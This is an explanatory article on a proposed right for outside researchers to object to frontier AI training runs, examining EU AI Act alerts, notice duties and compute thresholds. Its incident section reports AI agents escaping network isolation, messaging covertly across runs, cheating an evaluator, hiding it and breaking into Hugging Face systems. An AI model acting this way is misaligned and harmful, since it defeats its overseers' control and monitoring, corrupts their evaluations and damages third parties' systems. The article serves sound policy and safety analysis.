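# A right for outside safety researchers to object to a planned AI training run

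## What a right to object to AI training would be

A right to object to AI training would let safety researchers outside an AI company formally contest a planned training run before it starts, and would require someone to answer the objection or delay the run. A training run is a single planned use of computing power to create or change an AI model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to input. The right would matter mostly for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Only a handful of companies build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. No law in force in December 2026 appears to give outsiders this right in full, but parts of it exist in European law, in companies' voluntary promises and in the rules for other hazardous activities.

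### What counts as an objection

"Objection" has no settled legal meaning in AI policy. A legal right to object requires a strict definition, under which an objection is a formal, reasoned statement that a planned run should not start as proposed, and someone has a duty to answer it. The developer (the company or body that trains the model) has no such duty when a researcher only issues a warning, for example by posting an essay on the dangers of a coming run. The developer is also free to ignore advice, even advice it asked for. An audit finding records whether a company met some standard, usually afterward, and its consequences depend on the contract or law under which the auditor works.

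A veto is stronger than an objection. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, gives the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown without anyone having to be persuaded. An objector has to persuade a decision-maker, who can reject the objection and let the run go ahead. The objection may bring a hold, which is a time-limited bar on starting or continuing the run while the decision is made.

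Suppose a developer plans to train a model on hacking exercises, with automated monitoring of the training but not of the tests that follow. A university researcher learns of the plan and files a statement that the run should not start until the monitoring also covers the tests. Under a right to object, the developer or a regulator would have to reply with reasons by a fixed date. Today the researcher can send the same statement, but the developer does not have to answer.

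### How a frontier model is made, and where it can be stopped

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computing power. The developer starts with a network of random parameters, shows it vast amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. This takes weeks or months and gives the model its general abilities. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

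Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often with far less computing power. One kind, reinforcement learning, matters a good deal for this subject. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens behaviour that scored well. While a model in pre-training only predicts, one in reinforcement learning may run code and use software tools, typically inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model's actions can affect.

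Developers test saved copies of the model during and after training, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off to see its full abilities. Staff may then use the model inside the company (internal deployment), before any public release or without one.

If a run is stopped before pre-training, the model never exists. During training, the developer can halt and keep the latest saved copy, so a pause mainly loses time rather than work. If the stop comes before reinforcement learning, a risky test or internal deployment, the model exists but is kept from acting. A stop at release protects the public from the finished product but does nothing about the earlier stages. The US government has intervened at that late point. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several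 weeks in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. After release, a company can still switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but if it has published the weights, the file of learned parameters, it cannot recall the copies.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Most of the current argument about where to put the check goes back to what AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own, using software tools) did at OpenAI between May and July 2026. The agents got past network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They cheated an automated evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from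 *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September 2026 by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-mandated group of 40 experts.

The problems began in training, well before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started reinforcement learning runs in May and June for several research models it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet from environments that should have had no connection. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access around the same time.

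Nobody stopped the work after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, and OpenAI's technical report records that on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI wiped the message board while repairing the service, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know that the board existed or what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents built a new message board the next day.

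METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what followed. METR, which evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI stopped all training of the research model on 25 July. The company took about eight weeks from the first sighting by staff to understand what it had seen.

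An outsider can rely on some parts of this account more than others. METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment (though they accepted computing credits that they valued at about $400,000) and stood by their conclusions. But OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting. The scope also excluded the earlier events in training, which bear most directly on a check before training. The account of what happened in the May runs and who knew of it therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word, with some validation by CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged.

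In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the UN panel named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this emphasis and argue that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and pushed ordinary company liability aside. The disagreement matters for remedies in general, but an objector could use either reading, because the developer chooses both the sandbox's isolation, which may be weak, and the training method, which may reward cheating, before a run starts.

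### Before training or after?

The incident is the best evidence that advocates of an early check have. OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove most of the attack, so a check that applies only before release would not have covered it. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken out during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* The people harmed in such cases never chose to use the model.

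The risk of theft is another reason to raise objections before training. Once the weights exist, someone can copy them, and a later order to the developer does not bind the thief. OpenAI appears to take unwanted access seriously, since after the incident it moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and began to re-encrypt them. Such protection is unnecessary if the model is never trained.

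Sunk costs are another reason to object before training rather than after it. A developer that has spent months and a large budget on a model will resist leaving it unused, and so will its investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But companies sign such agreements long before any particular run, so an objection made just before training still comes after most of the capital is committed. The sunk-cost argument is sound for the cost of the run itself and the schedule built around it. Applied to the computing agreements, it supports intervening earlier, when companies order the chips.

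One argument against such a right is that there is little evidence to judge before a run. The model doesn't exist yet, and its abilities can be forecast only roughly from the planned computing power, data and training method. Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it can write malicious software or deceive its overseers. On this view, an objection before training asks a company to accept a definite delay because of a speculative harm, and a sensible regulator would wait for test results. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would check models at that later stage, before their broad release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave another reason for caution when he told Anadolu that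 AI companies gain from hype about the powers of their systems. A company's alarming statements about its own systems may therefore be marketing, which would make them weak evidence for an objection.

The usual reply is that by the time governments have reliable data, the technology may have moved on, which UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations explainer, calls the "evidence dilemma". But that reasoning would justify intervention against almost anything new. A better reply is that waiting for test results is not a safe default if the testing itself can do damage, as it did in the Hugging Face case. The agents broke into other people's systems during tests of how dangerous the model was, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for those tests.

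Still, the incident supports some objections much better than others. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. An outsider who read the plan could have spotted that gap without predicting what the model would be able to do. But OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the model, so no reader of the plan could have pointed to it in advance. A right that expired when the run began would not have covered this behaviour, which is a reason to let a hold apply to continuing a run as well as to starting one.

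Holds of this kind are feasible, at least when the developer wants one. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's largest planned run of that type was still on hold on 26 August. The company also promised clearer internal rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It did all of this voluntarily, and it decided what to pause and for how long. It reported significant cost and delay to its research, which gives some idea of the harm an unfounded objection could do to a company.

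### What an outsider can do today

An outside researcher can publish, advise, petition or complain. METR has published its investigation and urged companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and look for the root causes of the worst ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described. The UN panel's brief sets out options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations.

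The best-known petition of 2026 came from employees of AI developers. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 of them published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatures passed 1,200 within a day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories feared that AI systems that help build their successors could advance faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing such work. The statement does not ask for a pause, although Semafor described industry leaders as joining calls for one. Semafor also reported that President Trump had floated further controls on AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories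 he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, with support from a third party. The statement put nobody under a duty to reply, even though a chief executive had signed it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Their essay discusses governance and does not survey statutes, but the law does not seem to contradict their conclusion. The closest mechanism in force is the European Union's qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model that only an official scientific panel can send to the European Commission's AI Office. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent reviewers with access like an employee's, but the promise does not include the power to halt a run. Various proposals would let governments block training, but they would not by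 themselves give an outsider a way to make a government use that power.

A working right would need six parts. The first is notice, because people cannot object to a run they have not heard of, and the public learned of the May runs only after the damage. The second is a rule on who may object, which lawyers call standing. The third is access to enough facts about the plan to make a specific objection, with protection for the employees who supply them. The fourth is a standard of evidence that researchers can meet before the model exists and that screens out objections from rivals and cranks. The fifth is someone to decide the objection by a deadline, under rules that settle which side must prove its point and whether the run waits in the meantime. The sixth is a regulator with the legal power to prohibit the run or attach conditions to it, since a developer that loses could otherwise start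 training anyway.

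## The European Union's expert alert, the closest existing mechanism

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created the qualified alert, a warning that a scientific panel can send. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) since 2 August 2026. The alert comes closest to a right to object because independent researchers can start it on their own initiative, and a public authority then has two weeks to act on the warning or close it. But only 60 people can take part, they have to act as a group, and the law probably does not cover a training run that has not begun.

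### How an alert works

*Article 90* of the Act lets the panel send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a model meets those conditions if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An alert about those conditions can lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

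Neither ground requires proof. Published test results or an incident at another company could give the panel reason to suspect a risk. A general fear that AI is moving too fast is not a "concrete identifiable risk", so the panel has to name a model and a danger. The alert must also give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

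*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which the European Commission adopted to set up the panel, contains the rest of the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but sending it requires at least a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel. The panel's own rules may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If that procedure applied to alerts, the 31 votes would be easier to collect.

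Once the alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to investigate or correct, and it must close the alert if it decides not to. The Office can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the decision can come more than two weeks after the alert arrives. If the Office acts, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

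The Office has to decide whether to act on an alert, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain a decision to do nothing, even though it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. An alert also doesn't pause the developer's work. The developer can continue whatever worried the panel while the Office considers the alert and throughout any investigation that follows.

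The panel may lack the facts to write an alert, since most of what matters about a training run stays inside the company. It can ask the Commission to demand documents from the developer. A rapporteur, the member who leads a task, makes the request with the approval of at least a third of the members (20 on a full panel). The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office has two weeks to process the request and must take trade secrets into account. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the documents, and only for a limited time. On a full panel, the other 57 members would apparently have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence behind it.

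Members who start an alert themselves also do not choose the rapporteur. One article of the regulation gives that choice to the Commission, and another gives it to the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Either way, officials influence how much the panel can find out before it warns them.

### The panel and its record so far

The Commission chose the 60 members from applicants to an open call. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else. Each of those countries gets at least one member if a suitable person applies, and no country gets more than three. The Commission's list of members includes only two US nationals, Miles Brundage and Michael Chen, although most frontier developers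 are American. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, and the best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI. Most members work at universities, and the others come from independent research, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector.

The rules on conflicts of interest deal mainly with industry. Throughout their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They declare any interests that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. These rules should keep out an objector who wants to slow down a rival.

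The panel's independence from the Commission is weaker. The Commission appoints the members and the chair, and it pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members are unpaid for alerts they write on their own initiative. The Office has also made one member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel can still send an alert that the Office would rather not receive, but these arrangements do little to encourage it.

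So far the panel has acted as an adviser. It had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor how models reason, and AI that improves itself. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say, for each case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.

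At their first in-person regular meeting, on 23 November, members planned work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Commission also invited them to propose their own topics.

The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert. Neither the Commission's report of the November meeting nor its page about the panel mentions one. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but does not mention alerts by name. If the panel has issued none, this may be because it is six months old and the Office was already investigating the obvious cases. The absence of alerts would also mean that nobody knows how the Office would treat one it disagreed with.

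### What the AI Office can do about an alert

The AI Office can use its powers over developers without an alert, but an alert sets a deadline for the Office to decide whether to use them.

The Commission can begin by requesting documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. If it needs to know more, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, particularly after an alert about a concrete risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, allows this access to cover the weights and the computers that run the model, and to match the access the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can appoint panel members as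 evaluators without a further call for applicants, so a scientist who helped write an alert might later test the model it concerned.

The strongest powers are in *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. It can ask a provider (roughly, a developer that puts its model on the EU market) to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It can ask for steps to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Office may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

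Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, access or measures, or that breaks the Act's relevant rules. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The paper gives a lower limit of 1% for withholding information or access, but the Commission's text has one limit for every breach. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

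Evaluations and fines take time, so the power to issue urgent orders may matter more to an objector. Under the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on first appearances, that the provider has broken the Act. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a hold. The regulation's one example is an order that keeps a model off the market. The word "including" introduces that example, so other orders are possible, though suspending training would be a bold use of the power.

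The Office began cautiously. The European Commission has explained that the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers when dialogue fails. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after gaining the power to do so. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

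OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-ins by their agents before the public knew of them, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests in Dublin in October.

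Capacity may limit the Office more than the law does. It has around 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October report in The New Indian Express. The same report noted that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted this could happen again. A right of access under EU law is less useful if another government can delay access. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, argues that the Office needs more money, technical staff and political support.

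### Whether any of this reaches a model in training

An objection to a planned training run has to take effect before there is a product, but the AI Act mostly regulates products. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that planning, pre-training and later training all fall outside the Act if they come before any deployment. It argues that the Act does apply to internal deployment, but that would cover only a model that a company's own staff use, not one still in training.

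Other parts of the Act support the exclusion. The definition of a general-purpose model, in the copy at Springlex, leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, excludes product-oriented research as well as pure science, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer would therefore not lose the exclusion just because it hopes to sell the result.

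The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading has some basis, because the Act also requires companies to notify the Commission of the largest models, and the Commission applies that duty while the models are still in development. There is also a practical argument for it, since a company cannot manage a model's risks properly if it starts on release day.

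But when reporters asked about enforcement, officials gave narrower answers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that view, the Act begins to apply only after the damage has started, which is too late for someone objecting to a planned training run.

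The Commission has already applied this approach to one incident. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. That suggests the Commission sees some duties as binding before release. But Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

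The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale. The Office could ask whether the company had managed the risks from the start of pre-training, and could penalise it if it had not. A developer that expects to sell in Europe has reason to prepare for that question. For a research model that the company never means to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the question might never come up. The Commission's best argument there may be the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents acted in the real world when they broke into other companies' computers, but OpenAI had not planned to test them there.

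Even if the Commission is right about the duties, its powers do not fit them well. Its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to the market, so a company can comply and keep training. Mitigation measures could in principle include changes to training, such as better isolation or monitoring. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that they might include restrictions on internet access. But the Commission can request these measures only after it has evaluated the model, and before pre-training there is no model to evaluate. The alert has the same problem, because the panel must suspect that a model "poses" a risk, in the present tense.

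An alert has a stronger basis when a developer plans further training of a model that is already on the market. The exclusion covers work before a model reaches the market, so it does not obviously exempt a new round of reinforcement learning on an existing product, although the developer could argue that the result is a new model. There is also already a model to evaluate. An objection to a first pre-training run would have to rely on the Commission's broadest reading of the Act, and probably on an untested use of interim measures.

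### What researchers outside the panel can use

The Commission has opened three other routes to the AI Office, but none lets an independent researcher formally challenge how a developer handles a frontier model. The *AI Act Complaint Tool* looks the most open of the three. Any person or organisation can use it to report a suspected breach by an AI system under the Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. But the tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the main duties of model developers, so a researcher cannot use it to complain that a company has failed to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

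Complainants have to identify themselves. They get a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. The Office must also take valid complaints into account in its supervision, under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. That obligation is much weaker than a duty to decide by a date or to give reasons.

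Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints about Articles 53 to 55. They can complain only about models already on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission promises to examine their complaints. If it opens proceedings for a fine because of a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the complainant's views. The July regulation does not give the scientific panel this right. A safety group that sells a tool built on a developer's model might qualify to use the channel, but it would have to explain why, and it could not complain about a model still in training.

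The third route is for insiders. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider and lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among these people. The Office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. An evaluator under contract to a developer would probably qualify, but an academic who hears about a planned run from a friend at the company would not. The friend could file a report, which might well be the Office's best information about the planned run, but if feedback takes three months, the run could already be over.

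An outsider may do better to approach the panel. The Commission publishes the members' names and biographies, and any member can begin work on an alert. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing where outsiders give evidence for an alert. The Commission must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions. The university researcher in the earlier example, who wants monitoring extended to the tests that follow training, could send the evidence to members who work on loss of control and ask for a hearing. But no member has to reply, and 31 of them would have to agree before the AI Office had to make any decision.

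## How outsiders would learn of a planned training run

The university researcher in the earlier example heard of the developer's plan by luck. Until recently, even governments learned of new frontier models only when companies announced them or chose to tell them in advance, as Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A rule requiring notice would have to specify what the developer discloses, to whom, and how long before training starts. To find the gap in monitoring, the researcher would need a description of the monitoring as well as the model's size, and would need it early enough to argue for a change before the run.

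### The size of a run and how long it takes

Most rules and proposals use a run's size to decide whether the developer has to report it. A developer can estimate the size before it starts, because pre-training size depends almost entirely on how large the model is and how much data it reads. The usual estimate is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers cut text into short fragments called tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, which gives the factor of 6. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and the estimate for those models should count only the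 active parameters. The Commission also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. A regulator could use one method to check the other.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The run needs 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has 100,000 chips, and each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, a common chip. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 15 million seconds, or about 174 days.

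Suppose also that the law required notice 90 days before the training run started, gave outsiders 30 days to object, and required a decision two weeks before the start. These periods are illustrative, and no existing law contains them.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −120 | The developer reserves the chips and estimates the run's size |
| −90 | The developer files its notice |
| −60 | The period for objections ends |
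| −14 | The regulator decides on any objections |
| 0 | Pre-training starts |
| 3 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 29 | The run passes 10^26 FLOP |
| 174 | Pre-training ends and reinforcement learning can begin |

A developer that reserves its chips four months ahead could meet this timetable without delaying its run, as long as nobody objected. The timetable works less well for reinforcement learning, where the trouble at OpenAI began. That stage would start almost nine months after the notice filed before pre-training. The developer would probably have changed its plans for reinforcement learning by then, so it would have to file another notice.

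### What EU law requires

The main duty in force, in *Article 52* of the AI Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that it will. The condition is easy to check because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it. The illustrative run would use 60 times that amount.

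The two weeks start when the developer knows the run will pass the threshold, which may be well before training or just after it starts. The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that developers allocate computing power before a large pre-training run, so they should estimate the total before they start. In the example, the developer makes its estimate on day −120 and has to notify by day −106, more than three months before training. But a developer that made its estimate the day before the start could file on day 13, ten days after the run had passed the threshold. In either case, the developer would not have to wait for an answer. The guidelines do not bind developers, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can fine a company that fails to notify. So the duty to notify should apply before training if a large run is planned well in advance, but it does not guarantee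 anyone time to object.

The notice can be very short. It has to state the estimated computing power to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30%. A developer has to disclose more only if it argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It should then give the model's actual or forecast capabilities, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use. An objector would want these facts, but a developer that accepts the classification can leave them out.

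Outsiders do not see the notice. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But it sets no deadline for adding a model, and the list need not show what a developer plans to train next. The article also does not require the Commission to pass notices to the scientific panel, the only body that could respond with a qualified alert.

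A developer can train a model without giving notice if it does not intend the model for the European market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so OpenAI probably would not have had to give notice of its unreleased research model. The FAQ also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others, but a developer might not decide on such a use until after training.

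The other is further training by the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new round of reinforcement learning on a model it already knows about does not appear to need a new notice. This makes it easier to apply the Act's continuing duties to such training, but it also means the developer does not have to tell anyone outside the company about it.

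State laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An outsider may learn from a published safety framework how a company intends to handle dangerous models in general, but the framework need not include the start date of the next run.

### Proposals for earlier and fuller notice

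In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report large training runs every quarter. The rule would have covered runs of more than 10^26 operations and plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Developers would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have dealt with planned training and its protection against sophisticated attackers, according to another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2024).

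Developers would have reported every three months on the runs they planned for the next six months, so the bureau would have heard of a long-planned run three to six months before it started. That is enough time for an objection, but the reports would have gone to the government rather than to outside researchers. The bureau would have learned of a run planned and started between two reports only after it had begun. The proposal does not appear to have taken effect. It carried out an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

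Belfield proposes moving from notice to stricter oversight as the risks rise. At first, companies would only tell the government about planned frontier runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, possibly as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the developer's information security and the plans for testing, and independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually, regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Governments could enforce these steps by making access to the most advanced chips conditional on compliance.

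Belfield argues that the burden would be small, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each does so once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks. This is plausible for pre-training but less so for reinforcement learning, since OpenAI carried out several reinforcement learning runs in May and June.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, describes in more detail what a developer should submit. The developer would first report how much computing power it plans to use. If the run would use more than 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to file a Training Authorization Application with a new regulator and could not start until the regulator agreed. The regulator could also require an application for a smaller run if the model's design was new or unusual.

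The application has five parts. The developer describes the model, including its architecture, training data and intended use. It gives a timeline with the computing power for each stage of training, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during the run. It sets out its safety measures, which must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects. Finally, it shows that the data centres are secure enough to protect the model from theft.

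An objector would probably be most interested in the predictions. The developer has to give a range for each one and justify it, for example with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models that relate computing power to performance. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because predicting too much means paying for unnecessary precautions and predicting too little risks a pause in training. However, *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the methods may still miss abilities that appear suddenly.

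An application of this kind could have helped the university researcher, because its section on safety measures covers risks during early testing as well as training. But the researcher might not see it. A few outsiders would see it, because the board that reviews each application includes independent machine-learning experts. *Certified Safe* suggests public comment only on the requirements for releasing the model, which the regulator draws up while training is under way.

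### Where size thresholds fail

The size of a planned training run is a good trigger for notifying outsiders because developers can estimate it in advance and others can check it, though it is a much poorer guide to danger.

Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was the best model of 2021. Two years later, a model with only 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve. Growing budgets also push many ordinary models above it. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only twice the EU threshold. Belfield wants thresholds to rise so that they cover only the largest models, but a regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, would have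 to lower them as methods improve. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

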